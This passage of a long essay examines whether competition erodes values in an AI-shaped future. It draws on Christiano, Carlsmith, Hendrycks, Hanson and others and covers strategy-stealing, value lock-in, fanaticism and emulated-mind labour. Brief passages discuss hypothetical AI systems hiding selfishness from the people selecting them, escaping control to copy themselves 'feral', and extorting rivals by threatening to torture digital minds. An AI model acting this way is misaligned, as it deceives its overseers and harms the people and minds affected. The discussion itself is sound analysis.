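Assadi also raises a serious objection to acting on his own argument. He measures tractability as the difference between the risk with no effort and the risk with the best reasonably achievable effort. Many reasons for expecting an evolutionary future also suggest that decision-makers have little control over history. If competition overrides people's choices, it would probably also defeat their attempts to stop it.

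A high risk of value erosion is a weaker reason to act if effort can do little to reduce it, as another example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 50% chance that competition overrides nearly all choices. If it does, the risk is 90%, and the best effort reduces it by one percentage point. If it doesn't, the risk is 10%, and the best effort reduces it by five points. The overall risk is 50%, but the effort reduces it by only three points on average, and 2.5 of those come from the case where the risk was already low.

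The objection narrows the case for limiting competition to situations where selection is strong enough to erode values but people can still stop it. It doesn't automatically favour work on culture, because competition strong enough to defeat every attempt at coordination would also erode most cultural gains that put the people who hold them at a disadvantage.

The best reply is that stopping competition might take only one lasting change, whereas preserving a value that puts its holders at a disadvantage takes continual effort for as long as competition lasts. The country with the privacy law has to accept a loss every year, and every new government has to resist the temptation to repeal it. A lasting agreement that also bound its rivals would remove that temptation. So even if people have had little control over most of history, they could still change its course once by acting when they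 had unusual influence.

Such a moment may be near. If selection is as weak now as Tomasik thinks, what people happen to feel and do may influence the future more than at most other times in life's history. Assadi adds that for most of history people lacked the technology to coordinate globally, so their past failures may be weak evidence of what is possible now. Catastrophes can also create openings for coordination. Bostrom notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars.

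In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe said that history isn't simply the sum of everyone's efforts, because social systems sometimes counteract those efforts. The economies of Germany and Japan, for instance, returned to their pre-war paths within a decade of the devastation of the Second World War. He wants people to direct their efforts to places where they have a lot of leverage and the effects will last.

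This reply shows that limiting competition could work, but it provides little evidence that it will. Dafoe describes the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1945 and 1946, which seems to have been such a moment. A few individuals had enormous influence over the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, almost scuttled it, and the American negotiator Bernard Baruch distorted it and advocated it poorly. Individual choices evidently mattered a great deal, but the attempt failed, so people who see such an opportunity may not manage to use it.

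It is also unclear how many shields involve only a single change. Treaties need monitoring and enforcement for as long as they last, so they require continual steering too. A singleton that could suppress every challenge would come closer, but people have good reason to fear one. So would a defensive advantage that followed from the laws of physics, though people may not be able to create one. Assadi suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting world government, but coordination probably needs the most upkeep of these options.

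For a donor, the practical implications may be modest. Dafoe predicts that any blueprint for the international control of AI written many years in advance is almost guaranteed to fail, but he thinks trying to write one is still useful because it builds expertise, credibility and access to decision-makers. Money spent on limiting competition today would therefore mostly fund preparation for an opportunity that may not come.

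### What the shield would protect

The case for limiting competition first is weaker than it looks, because limiting competition protects bad values as well as good ones. It could even spare fanatics the consequences of mistakes such as ISIS's defence of Dabiq.

A cultural gain can also be useful if it lasts only until someone builds the shield. If a gain shrank by 2% a year, about 55% of it would remain after 30 years but only 0.2% after 300. Moderating culture could therefore do a lot of good if a shield were likely within a few decades, because it would affect who built the shield and what they used it for.

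Preventing an evolutionary future is also different from preventing suffering. Assadi leaves the question of how good or bad an evolutionary future would be to future work. He argues that it could be an existential catastrophe, but a future only has to fall drastically short of the best possible one to count as that. A galaxy full of moderately happy beings might count if something vastly better had been possible. Someone whose priority is to prevent extreme suffering would have much less reason to worry about that outcome.

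In Assadi's example of digital minds, competition might give them more joy in their work or more fear of underperforming. In Bostrom's extreme version, they lose consciousness altogether because it doesn't help them compete. The minds might produce much the same output in each case, but fearful minds could suffer on an enormous scale, while unconscious ones couldn't suffer at all. Assadi's paper alone therefore doesn't show that stopping an evolutionary future would reduce suffering.

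Tomasik, who is mainly concerned with suffering, comes closer to making that case. He thinks concern for the welfare of the powerless would probably fade away if competition returned in full force. He is therefore somewhat more optimistic about a future without Darwinian competition, in which there would also be less pressure to make minds learn as fast as possible. But he doesn't expect suffering to end. Artificial minds might still learn through something like pain, and people with complete control over their future might choose to run vast simulations of life as it evolved on Earth, including all its misery.

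## Whether inherited values survive competition

The case for limiting competition before reducing fanaticism assumes that values that drain their holders' resources lose influence to values that don't. The main reason to doubt this is strategy-stealing, in which people who care about the distant future do whatever their most ruthless rivals do and pursue their own goals only once the contest is over. If they can do this, competition need not change which values end up dominant. The values people hold today, including those of fanatics, could then matter for a very long time.

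### Compete now, choose later

In *Why might the future be good?*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argues against the common fear that humanity is moving towards ruthless competition and a loss of empathy. In his view, people have a reason to survive, gather resources and defend them, whatever they want from the far future. Suppose an altruist wants to fill the universe with happy people, and her rival wants to fill it with copies of himself. If she started making people happy at once, he could expand unopposed. She would do better to gather resources as fast as he does, or join others in stopping him, and spend her share later.

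On this view, competition favors patient people, whatever they want. If two investors start with the same sum and earn 5% a year, one who reinvests the full return will have 2.6 times as much after a century as one who spends a fifth of it each year. Christiano expects something similar in politics and family life, where people who care more about the future put more effort into shaping it.

The argument is clearest for space colonization. Suppose two civilizations start colonizing at about the same time, one wanting to create happy lives and the other wanting only to expand. Both send out probes that build more probes wherever they land. Each probe already has to carry an AI, star charts and extensive engineering knowledge, so an instruction to create happy lives later would add almost nothing to the load. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, they would fall a hundredth of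 a light year behind over a journey of ten billion light years. The expansion of the universe also limits how far anyone can travel, so such a small handicap has no time to build up. One in a trillion is only a guess, but the handicap could be considerably larger without mattering much.

History doesn't look like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, mostly don't work backwards from distant goals. Evolution couldn't produce creatures that multiplied and acquired things as part of a long-term plan, so it gave them drives that lead them to do so. The second is that organizations have a similar problem. Those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while those with other goals find it hard to pursue growth as a means without compromising those goals.

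The other explanation is that people can't copy their values reliably. Children don't simply adopt their parents' goals. A charitable foundation can grow only by hiring, and its new staff gradually shift its values back towards those of the population they come from. Christiano thinks machine intelligence could remove both obstacles, since it might plan far ahead and pass on its goals intact.

A commenter objected that this would require people to build such systems before too much further evolution had taken place, and to give them the altruistic values people still had by then. The systems would also have to compete successfully with rivals that had less stable values but perhaps more efficient designs. Christiano agreed that values could change in important ways during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably handle this, and put the probability above 50%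 but below 90%.

Even if strategy-stealing works, it protects every long-term preference equally. Christiano expects most people's preferences about the far future to be fairly benign, partly because people tend to give socially praiseworthy answers when they think about distant things. He admits his impressions come mostly from academics and intellectuals. The survey about hell is less reassuring, because some respondents endorsed eternal punishment, and that preference is about as long-term as one can be. If even a few of them were patient and powerful, strategy-stealing would preserve their influence into the far future too.

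### What a small yearly cost does

Suppose two states, North and South, each hold half of the world's resources and grow by 3% a year. After a century, both are about 19 times richer, and each still holds half. North may want a compassionate future and South a cruel one, but their goals don't affect their shares as long as both reinvest in the same way.

Now suppose North refuses to use a production method that causes suffering, and gives up a small fraction *c* of its resources every year as a result. After *n* years, the ratio of North's resources to South's is

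(1 − *c*)ⁿ

The growth rate drops out because it multiplies both sides equally. North's share of the total is this ratio divided by one plus the ratio:

| Yearly cost to North | Share after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 49.8% | 47.5% | 26.9% |
| 0.1% | 47.5% | 26.9% | under 0.01% |
| 1% | 26.8% | under 0.01% | practically zero |

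A cost ten times smaller takes about ten times as long to reduce North's influence by the same amount. A cost of 0.1% a year would barely show up in a century of economic statistics, but it would nearly eliminate North's influence over ten thousand years of competition.

A value harms North's position much less if it uses up resources once rather than repeatedly. If North gave up 5% of its resources at the start and then grew as fast as South, it would hold 48.7% of the total for ever.

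The example leaves out war. South might attack before North's share had dwindled to nothing, since a state with a quarter of the world's resources may not be able to defend them. The example also leaves out any benefit of holding the value. If North's restraint made other countries more willing to trade with it, North could lose nothing on balance, or even gain.

### When rivals' strategies can't be copied

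In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about advanced AI, asks whether good values can survive competition. He thinks human workers will be unable to compete with advanced AI, but that this need not doom human values, because AI systems could act on those values for them, just as parents can hire a security guard to protect their children without being good at guarding themselves. He also assumes, for the sake of argument, that people can give AI systems whatever goals they like, and argues that good values might still lose.

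Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from ordinary wasteful competition. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so both have a reason to want an agreement. He is fairly hopeful that better technology will help rivals make and keep such agreements, but some rivals may not want them.

His main example is what he calls "locust-like" values, which consist only of wanting to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning up a whole galaxy would let a civilization reach the next one 1% faster. A civilization with locust-like values would do it, but one that wanted to use the galaxy for something else would not, even if it only wanted to make paperclips. Offering the first civilization a deal to stop would be pointless, because burning resources is what it wants.

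How much this matters depends on the physics of space colonization, in which Carlsmith claims no expertise. He is struck by how confidently people tell him that defenders would have the advantage in space warfare. One commenter on the talk put the probability of a defender's advantage at around 80%, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose roughly 20% of the future's expected value. These are guesses, but they show how much strategy-stealing relies on the assumption that people can keep what they have gathered.

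Few people today have anything like locust values. Carlsmith's other examples are more ordinary:

- Some people won't lie, cheat or steal, so they can't copy a rival who does.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny.
- People who care about frail biological humans have to protect them, which gives enemies something to attack.
- Someone who doesn't mind if their successors' values drift can save the expense of preventing it.
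- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
- Actors who don't stop to reflect may move faster, even if they make mistakes by their own standards.

These handicaps add up differently over time. Keeping a fixed number of humans safe might cost roughly the same amount each year, so its share of a growing economy would shrink. A rule against exploiting suffering workers could cost a constant share of output, as in North's case, so those who follow it would keep falling further behind.

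If the most competitive strategy involves causing suffering, people who want to prevent s-risks face a particular problem. A fanatic who wants to build a hell at the end of the contest can postpone it without giving anything up. Someone who wants as little suffering as possible can't run an economy of miserable artificial minds for a thousand years before acting on their compassion, because by then they would have caused much of the suffering they wanted to prevent. Strategy-stealing may therefore protect long-term cruelty better than it protects compassion, though this is an inference from Carlsmith's example.

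Christiano returned to the subject in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for anything an unaligned AI could do to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something analogous and gain a similar amount of "flexible influence". In the comments, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of Christiano's proposals, pointed out that influence is only useful if people can later turn it into what they really want. He also doubted that people could copy every strategy, because some may be too complex or subtle to understand. In that case, an AI that deferred to its users' mistakes would do worse than one with no users to defer to.

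Christiano replied that he had in mind an AI that pursues a broad request, such as gaining influence while keeping the user in control, rather than one that follows its user's business ideas. He did share a related worry that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and strategy-stealing doesn't help people who don't try it.

A comment titled *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that simple goals have an advantage, because goals that are easy to check are easier to build into AI systems and institutions and easier for many actors to coordinate around. A company can check its profits every quarter, but it would struggle to measure whether its software suffers. The comment also notes that the original argument for strategy-stealing applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is always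 the other's gain. In the real world, someone can threaten to destroy what other people value, and such threats work better against people who care what happens.

### Natural selection or selective breeding

Hendrycks argues that natural selection favours AI systems over humans, and his argument, unlike strategy-stealing, doesn't require actors who plan. He thinks AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, so selection will act on AI systems and only its intensity is in question. He expects it to produce selfishness, by which he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this.

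Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets these minimal conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Their main example is dogs, which meet the conditions because they vary, inherit their temperaments, and differ in how many offspring they have. But humans did the selecting, breeding many dogs to be meek and obedient and often killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding, so the outcome is close to the opposite of selfishness.

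Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI systems undergo selection in the minimal sense, which includes deliberate breeding. But his predictions about selfishness rely on what happens under blind selection, when nobody controls who reproduces. Hendrycks discusses the distinction in an appendix, where he says it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions for natural selection hold, but they think it is decisive for which traits spread.

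They also argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian, an idea they take from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the most clearly Darwinian cases, offspring inherit from one or two parents, and variation comes from many small, undirected changes. AI developers, by contrast, borrow ideas from competitors, sometimes redesign large parts of a system at once, and have some idea of what a change will do before they make it.

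This is a good reply to the claim that selection makes selfish AI nearly inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that directed breeding would be kind. Boudry and Friederich stress that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Farmers have kept control of chicken breeding too, but because customers paid for cheap meat, they bred birds that grow so fast that many struggle to walk.

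Competition therefore still influences what the breeders select, because the market limits which systems a company can afford to copy. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that markets can produce results that no participant wanted, but they argue that even ruthless market competition differs from blind selection and needn't favour the same dispositions. They draw comparisons with nuclear power and aviation. Hendrycks also cites aviation, noting that deaths on American commercial flights fell by 95% over 20 years, but he attributes the fall to regulation.

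Both explanations of aviation safety are plausible, because passengers avoid dangerous airlines and regulators hold every airline to the same rules. But neither applies very well to AI systems that can suffer. Such systems aren't customers, so they can't switch to a competitor, and they can't vote for regulation. The comparison therefore gives more reason to expect AI to be safe for its users than to have a good life.

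The two sides also disagree about deception. A selfish AI that understood how people were selecting it could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich reply that this argument assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without the designers noticing and selecting against it. Hendrycks points out that societies have punished deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of it, because people behave well when they might get caught. His example suggests that people can select against a hidden trait and fail to eliminate it, but it doesn't show that the trait would become dominant.

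Their disagreement narrows considerably if AI systems escape human control. Boudry and Friederich say that systems which copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power or money would have "gone feral" and could be a grave danger. They add that selection might not be blind even then, since an intelligent system could deliberately design its own successors. It would presumably try to pass on its goals, and the outcome would again depend on whether those goals put its successors at a competitive disadvantage.

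### How AI could preserve goals

*AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) makes the strongest claims about preserving values. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do essentially any intellectual task a human can) would make it possible to preserve detailed values without loss far into the future, and to build institutions that competently pursued them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

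Storing the information is the easier part. Suppose each of three copies of a file has a one-in-a-million chance per year of having a particular digit wrong. If a computer compares the copies every year and goes with the majority, it will get that digit wrong only when at least two copies have it wrong in the same year. If failures are independent, the chance is about three in a trillion per year. More copies would reduce it further.

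The interpretation of values is harder to preserve than their wording. A constitution's text can stay the same for centuries while judges change how they read it. An AI that understood what the founders wanted could apply their wishes to situations they never imagined, and later systems could consult an unaltered copy of that AI if they suspected their own judgement had drifted. Religions and states have never had such a source to consult long after their founders died.

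But preserving a value perfectly doesn't reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's claim about million-year institutions assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set one up and give it the means to defend itself. North could preserve its compassionate constitution perfectly and still lose its resources to South at 1% a year. Error correction only prevents drift, so protection from competitors has to come from something else, such as one of the conditions Assadi lists.

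More faithful copying could even make selection stronger. Christiano notes that selection can act only on traits that parents reliably pass on, so it has had little effect on detailed values in humans. If AI systems could pass on their exact goals, selection could act on those goals directly. A goal that put a system at a competitive disadvantage might stop doing so if it changed slightly with each generation, but exact copying would preserve the disadvantage.

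MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, uses the weaker idea of *persistent path dependence*, in which early events continue to affect how good the future is without fully determining it. AI-run institutions could cause this, as could longer lives, since death has until now regularly removed powerful people along with their convictions. People might also design their successors' minds, or alter their own so that their views never changed. All of these would strengthen the inheritance of values, and a fanatic could use any of them as easily as a liberal. They would make the most difference if competition had weakened by the time they became available.

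### Persistence and selection in history

The best-known evidence for long cultural inheritance is about antisemitism. During the Black Death of 1348–50, people in many German towns blamed the Jews for the plague and murdered them, while people in other towns did not. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth compared antisemitism in the two groups of towns nearly 600 years after the plague. Towns with medieval pogroms had more violence against Jews in the 1920s and more votes for the Nazi Party. They also deported more Jews after 1933 and sent more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*.

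The result is alarming, partly because many German towns expelled their Jews after the Middle Ages and had few or no Jewish residents for long periods. Parents seem to have passed on hatred of people their children had never met. But for much of the time the hatred put its holders at very little disadvantage, because a town without Jews had no Jewish trade to lose. The example of North and South implies that such a value could last for centuries, so the study is better evidence that values are inherited under weak selection than that they survive strong selection.

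Voigtländer and Voth also found that the pattern was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. Hostility to outsiders may have lost people business in trading cities, which would fit with selection against values that put their holders at a disadvantage. Or newcomers may simply have diluted the local culture without any selection. Either way, the finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to moderate political culture, because it suggests that even a very old hatred can fade in a city that opens to trade or immigration.

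All research of this kind calls for some caution. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019), the economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 studies from leading journals that link present-day outcomes to the distant past. He argues that neighbouring places resemble one another for many reasons. If a hundred towns in one region share a history and vote alike, they may provide little more evidence than a single town would, yet standard methods can treat them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence. To test this, Kelly replaced the historical variable with artificial noise that had similar values in nearby places. In most cases, the noise explained the modern outcome better than the historical variable did.

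Kelly's result gives reason to doubt the statistical confidence reported across the whole literature, though it doesn't prove any particular study wrong. Comparing towns also shows only relative differences. One town can remain more antisemitic than its neighbour for centuries while both become much less antisemitic, and the overall level matters most for the future.

The evidence for selection comes from much longer periods. *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity* (Turchin and colleagues, 2022) used Seshat, a large database of past societies, to study why societies became bigger and more complex over the last ten thousand years. It tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations. The best-supported explanation combined more productive agriculture with the spread of military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry in the first millennium BCE.

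This fits Assadi's account of farming and suggests that competition can push very different societies in the same direction. But it concerns institutions more than ultimate values. Rome and Han China both built large states with professional officials and big armies, but their people had different gods and different ideas about how to live. War may have forced rulers to collect taxes efficiently while leaving them fairly free to decide what the taxes were ultimately for. If that is typical, competition selects strongly for means and only weakly for ends, which is roughly what we would expect from strategy-stealing. Still, a few thousand years may be too short for small competitive disadvantages to affect which ultimate values people hold.

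### How large a cost, and for how long

Whether selection dominates depends mainly on how much a value disadvantages its holders and how long competition continues before people or AI systems lock in their values. In the example of North and South, holders of a value who start with half of the world's resources and lose 1% a year relative to their rivals will fall to a 1% share in about 460 years. If lock-in came after only 30 years, they would have to lose about 14% a year to fall that far. Few values are that disadvantageous. Anyone who expects transformative AI to lock in values within a few decades should therefore expect inheritance to matter a lot, unless AI makes these disadvantages much larger or competition much faster.

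The example is difficult to apply directly to AI systems because its losses are yearly, while the outcome for AI depends on the number of rounds of copying and selection before lock-in. That number is much harder to forecast than a date.

Good estimates of how much moral restrictions disadvantage competitors also seem to be lacking. Researchers could compare companies or countries that are alike except that some accept a moral restriction. If those with the restriction kept losing market share or territory even after they had time to adapt, that would suggest strong selection against it. If they suffered one setback and then grew as fast as the rest, inherited values would seem more likely to survive. Researchers would also have to count the benefits of restrictions, because a company with strict rules may find it easier to attract staff and customers.

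How widely people hold a value at the start also matters, which is a reason not to dismiss cultural work even under fairly strong selection. Suppose nearly everyone accepted a ban on inflicting extreme suffering, and defectors controlled only a millionth of the world's resources. If complying with the ban slowed the growth of a group's resources by one percentage point a year, and nobody enforced it, the defectors would still need almost 1,400 years to control half.

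## Whether competition favours cruelty, indifference or cooperation

North lost influence because it refused to profit from suffering. A state that inflicted suffering out of hatred would have a similar problem. If it spent 1% of its resources every year on tormenting its enemies while its rivals invested theirs, it would fall behind as fast as North did. Strong selection should therefore make cruelty for its own sake rarer, at least while the competition lasts. (A patient fanatic could still wait until it was over.)

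But cruelty can also be useful. Suppose a powerful AI system demands 2 units of resources from each of twenty rivals and threatens to torture digital minds they care about if they refuse. If nineteen rivals comply and one refuses, the AI gains 38 units and uses 10 to carry out the torture, although it takes no pleasure in doing so. Harsh punishment can be useful in a similar way by deterring others, and exploitation is useful whenever miserable workers produce more than contented ones with the same resources.

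Strong selection would therefore change both the kind and the amount of suffering to expect. Hatred would probably cause less suffering, while threats and cheap production would cause more.

### Fanatics as competitors

Fanatics can only act on their hatred if they survive the competition. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* predicts that they will probably lose a long competition because their handicaps add up. The historical cases that follow are the paper's own examples.

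Dogmatism leads to bad decisions. Mao's Great Leap Forward caused one of the deadliest famines in history, and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor brought an isolationist America into the war. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme is also said to have failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". That can't be the whole explanation, since Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, was a leading figure in the programme.

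Fanatics also have trouble keeping allies and talented people. Hitler and Stalin cooperated for almost two years before Hitler broke their pact. Liberal democracies find it easier to ally with countries they disagree with, and together they control about 75% of the world's economic output. Many of the Jewish scientists who fled the Nazis later helped defeat them. A regime can close its borders to stop people leaving, as North Korea has done, but this doesn't attract talented people from abroad.

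Ruthlessness is the fanatics' main advantage. Lenin and Mao took power by force, which more scrupulous people might not have attempted. The Soviet Union built a vast biological weapons programme despite the taboo against such weapons, and Iran sent child soldiers into human wave attacks. But ruthlessness doesn't always help. Nazi doctors and Japan's Unit 731 carried out experiments certain to kill their subjects, and such experiments don't seem to have given any country a large advantage so far.

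Fanatical regimes also tend to put the military first. North Korea probably spends around a quarter of its output on its armed forces and nuclear weapons, even though many of its people are malnourished. On average, full democracies spend about 40% less on their militaries than authoritarian states do. If that gap applied to shares of output, liberal democracies' greater wealth would currently still let them outspend authoritarian states by 1.8 to 1, even if authoritarian states produced all the rest of the world's output.

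People are more likely to believe a fanatic's threats than a fanatic's promises. Someone who thinks you are evil may well carry out a threat to kill you, but you would be unwise to rely on their offer of protection. A reputation for fanaticism therefore makes it easier to extort concessions but harder to find allies.

High birth rates are another possible advantage. Religious fundamentalists tend to have more children than secular people, and the Nazis encouraged births through their Lebensborn programme. But communist regimes came to govern more than a third of humanity in a few decades, far faster than any group could grow by having children.

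Advanced AI would probably change this balance. Birth rates would matter less if software did most of the work and fighting. Losing scientists would also matter less, because AI systems that did research couldn't emigrate. Dogmatism might become a greater handicap if fanatics insisted on AI systems that shared their beliefs, although those systems might learn to flatter their owners while reasoning normally about everything important. Ruthlessness and credible threats would presumably remain useful, so the fanatics' past defeats may not predict how they would fare with advanced AI.

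Competition between states has also removed some of the worst regimes. According to the paper, internal protest has never overthrown the most totalitarian ones. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. Ruling out conquest would prevent terrible wars, but it would also remove one of the few things that have ended fanatical rule.

### Why concern for suffering may become rarer

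Indifference to suffering probably has fewer competitive disadvantages than hatred. According to an argument called the Upside-focused Colonist Curse, the civilizations that expand furthest will tend to care little about suffering. "Upside-focused" groups want to create as much of what they value as possible and don't mind the suffering this causes. Humane groups value happiness too, but they also want to avoid suffering, so they have a reason to expand carefully.

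Suppose that settling space at full speed creates 10 units of happiness and 2 units of suffering per star system. A more careful method creates the same happiness and only 0.5 units of suffering per system, but it settles 900 systems in the time the fast method settles 1,000. The upside-focused group counts only happiness, so it prefers the fast method, which creates 10,000 units instead of 9,000. The humane group subtracts the suffering, so it prefers the careful method, which comes to 8,550 units instead of 8,000.

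Now suppose both groups compete for the same 1,000 systems, each using its preferred method. The humane group ends up with about 474. It could get 500 by hurrying, but it would value those at only 4,000 units, compared with 4,500 for the 474 it settled carefully. It accepts a smaller share because of what it values, even if it understands the competition perfectly.

In the long run, a 10% handicap for the humane group could nearly eliminate concern for suffering or only make it somewhat less common, depending on whether the loss compounds. If every settlement founds new ones and the two groups' relative rates stay the same, the humane group's holdings shrink by 10% relative to its rival's each round. If the groups start out equal, it would have about 11% of the total after twenty rounds. If the groups instead expand in different directions through empty space, and the humane group travels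 at 90% of its rival's speed, it fills 0.9³, or about 73%, as much volume. It then keeps about 42% of the total however long they travel.

The argument assumes that fast expansion causes suffering that the humane group could reduce only by slowing down. This might be true if pain helps artificial minds learn, or if expanding quickly leads to more conflict. The argument also assumes that the humane group cannot postpone its precautions until the race is over, as a strategy-stealing approach would require. Some precautions do seem hard to postpone. For example, a civilization would need a plan for avoiding conflict with other civilizations before it met them, and would need to guard against sabotage of its values from the start.

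The argument also assumes that nobody can enforce limits on the fastest groups. Humane people could join an upside-focused project and argue for caution from within, but they might lose influence if they kept slowing it down. Finally, the argument holds only if other things are equal. Indifference might drive away allies, or humane groups might be better at avoiding wars, though nobody has data on any of this.

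Still, the claim is narrower than Dafoe's idea of value erosion, because it is only about concern for suffering. Competition might make that concern rare while leaving plenty of room for art or pleasure. If so, people in the future might create a lot of happiness without help from today's altruists, but nobody could rely on them to prevent suffering. One response would be to develop safeguards that require almost no money or effort to use, since even people who care only slightly about suffering might adopt them.

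### When misery is productive

Much of the debate about whether competition rewards exploitation concerns Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In his scenario, people scan human brains in enough detail to run them as software, creating emulated minds, or "ems". A company that needs a thousand programmers can copy one excellent programmer a thousand times. Labour becomes almost unlimited, so ems' wages fall to roughly the cost of the computers they run on. Hanson assumed that brain emulation would arrive before human-level AI, which looks much less likely now than it did then. But the same economic questions would apply to any digital workers who can suffer.

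Hanson doesn't regard this world as a dystopia. Ems wouldn't need to go hungry or get sick, and most would be copies of people who enjoy hard work. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes one of the odder possibilities. An em spends every day on holiday, and each morning its employer makes a thousand copies of it, puts them to work for 24 hours and deletes them. Nearly all ems are therefore working at any given time, though they remember a life of leisure.

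The economist Bryan Caplan is less optimistic. In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, on his blog Bet On It, he argues that owners would copy the most docile workaholics and threaten them with pain or death. Hanson had pointed out that employers rarely use pain in advanced industrial jobs today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate people well. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if they were treated this way, which slaves can't do. Even Stalin's nuclear scientists, who did extremely complex work, feared execution if they took too long.

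In response, Hanson reviewed the economics of slavery in *The Future of Slavery*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He concludes that whether harsh treatment is profitable depends on the job. Owners used pain most in simple work such as rowing galleys, mining and picking cotton. On plantations in the American South, the threat of pain plausibly increased output. In jobs that required judgement or gave workers a chance to commit sabotage, owners tended to allow more freedom and let slaves keep some of what they earned. Hanson expects most em jobs to be of this kind. He concedes that full control might be more efficient in a few jobs, and that if slavery were legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill all of those few jobs.

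A commenter on Hanson's post added that there would be little to gain from enslaving workers who already earned barely enough to exist. If an em's wage were 0.1% above subsistence, an owner who spent 0.1% on monitoring would lose the entire profit. But the owner could raise one em in a very harsh environment and then copy it. The copies would already be afraid, so frightening them would cost very little.

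Hanson's historical evidence seems better than Caplan's on how to motivate ordinary human workers, but no owner in history could edit workers' minds. Alexander worries that employers might suppress ems' other desires, give them the equivalent of permanent stimulants, or control their brains' reward centres directly. He also fears an economy that eventually serves no one, in which automated companies make goods only for one another. Hanson answers in *Alexander on Age of Em* that many human habits are useful, because breaks make people more productive, wandering minds notice hidden problems, and love helps people form working relationships. He therefore expects competition to adapt these traits rather than remove them, but he offers no long-term guarantees.

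Someone who wants to prevent suffering would judge these futures differently from Alexander. A worker who wants only to work might not suffer, even if most people would find that life horrifying. Caplan's docile workaholics might not need punishment either. Pain becomes a problem on a huge scale if it motivates digital minds more efficiently than contentment does, and nobody knows whether it would.

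The dispute also depends on people's initial moral attitudes. In *Caplan Debate Status*, Hanson says that Caplan expects ems to start out as slaves because most humans wouldn't consider them human, and so the law wouldn't protect them. Hanson thinks the first ems would be successful people who volunteered for scanning in a world that already banned slavery. On both views, early laws matter, and those laws would depend on who people thought deserved protection.

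### Cooperation and its limits

The AI researcher Beren Millidge is more hopeful. In a December 2025 talk, he disputed the fear that competition among trillions of AI systems would eliminate every value except the desire to grow. He argued that human values themselves came from harsh competition. People who worked together could defeat people who didn't, so evolution produced affection and friendship, as well as anger, which motivates people to punish cheats.

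He doesn't expect a single ruthless type to take over, either. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet have evolved into a great variety of forms. When one species becomes very common, others gain more from evolving ways to counter it, which reduces its advantage. Similarly, rival states often unite against the strongest.

Millidge says that competition leads to cooperation only under certain conditions, including repeated dealings, good memories and roughly equal power. Game theory shows why these matter. Suppose two AI systems each earn 3 units per round if they cooperate and 1 if neither does. One that betrays a cooperating partner earns 5 that round, but the partner never cooperates again. If there is always an 80% chance of another round, steady cooperation earns 15 units on average and immediate betrayal only 9. If the chance is 20%, betrayal earns 5.25 and cooperation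 3.75.

The result changes if the weaker partner can't retaliate or leave. With an 80% chance of another round, the stronger system could exploit it every time and earn 25 units instead of 15. Farm animals are in roughly this position, and suffering digital workers might be too.

AI systems might cooperate better than people do, because they could remember every past betrayal and perhaps inspect one another's thoughts. But Millidge also mentions that they could break his conditions for cooperation if one system became much more powerful than the rest, if systems merged, or if they became clever enough to work out exactly when betrayal would benefit them. Humans can't work this out, so they rely on simple rules such as not stealing. Millidge thinks many human values are rules of this kind.

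Commenters on the talk accepted much of this but doubted that it was reassuring. One argued that real friendship means caring about a friend for their own sake, whereas an AI that cooperates only for strategic reasons will stop as soon as cooperation no longer benefits it. Others noted that AI systems might cooperate only with one another, and that human cooperation has done little for most other species. Someone who appears to be Millidge agreed in a reply that competition doesn't always produce goodness and that cooperation among AI systems might not include humans.

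Tomasik reaches a similar view from biology. He notes that cooperation has evolved repeatedly, in multicellular organisms, ant colonies and human states. He expects powerful agents to keep helping others who can return the favour, perhaps more than they do now, but he is much less sure about compassion for those who can't. Strategic altruists might keep some power, though he expects them to remain a minority. Selfish people could be just as patient, especially if they expected to live for billions of years.

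Cooperation doesn't by itself prevent suffering. An animal's cells cooperate almost perfectly, but the animal can still feel pain. A civilization of cooperating AI systems could likewise contain minds that suffer. Tomasik also doubts that ending Darwinian competition would end suffering.

### Which suffering each strategy would prevent

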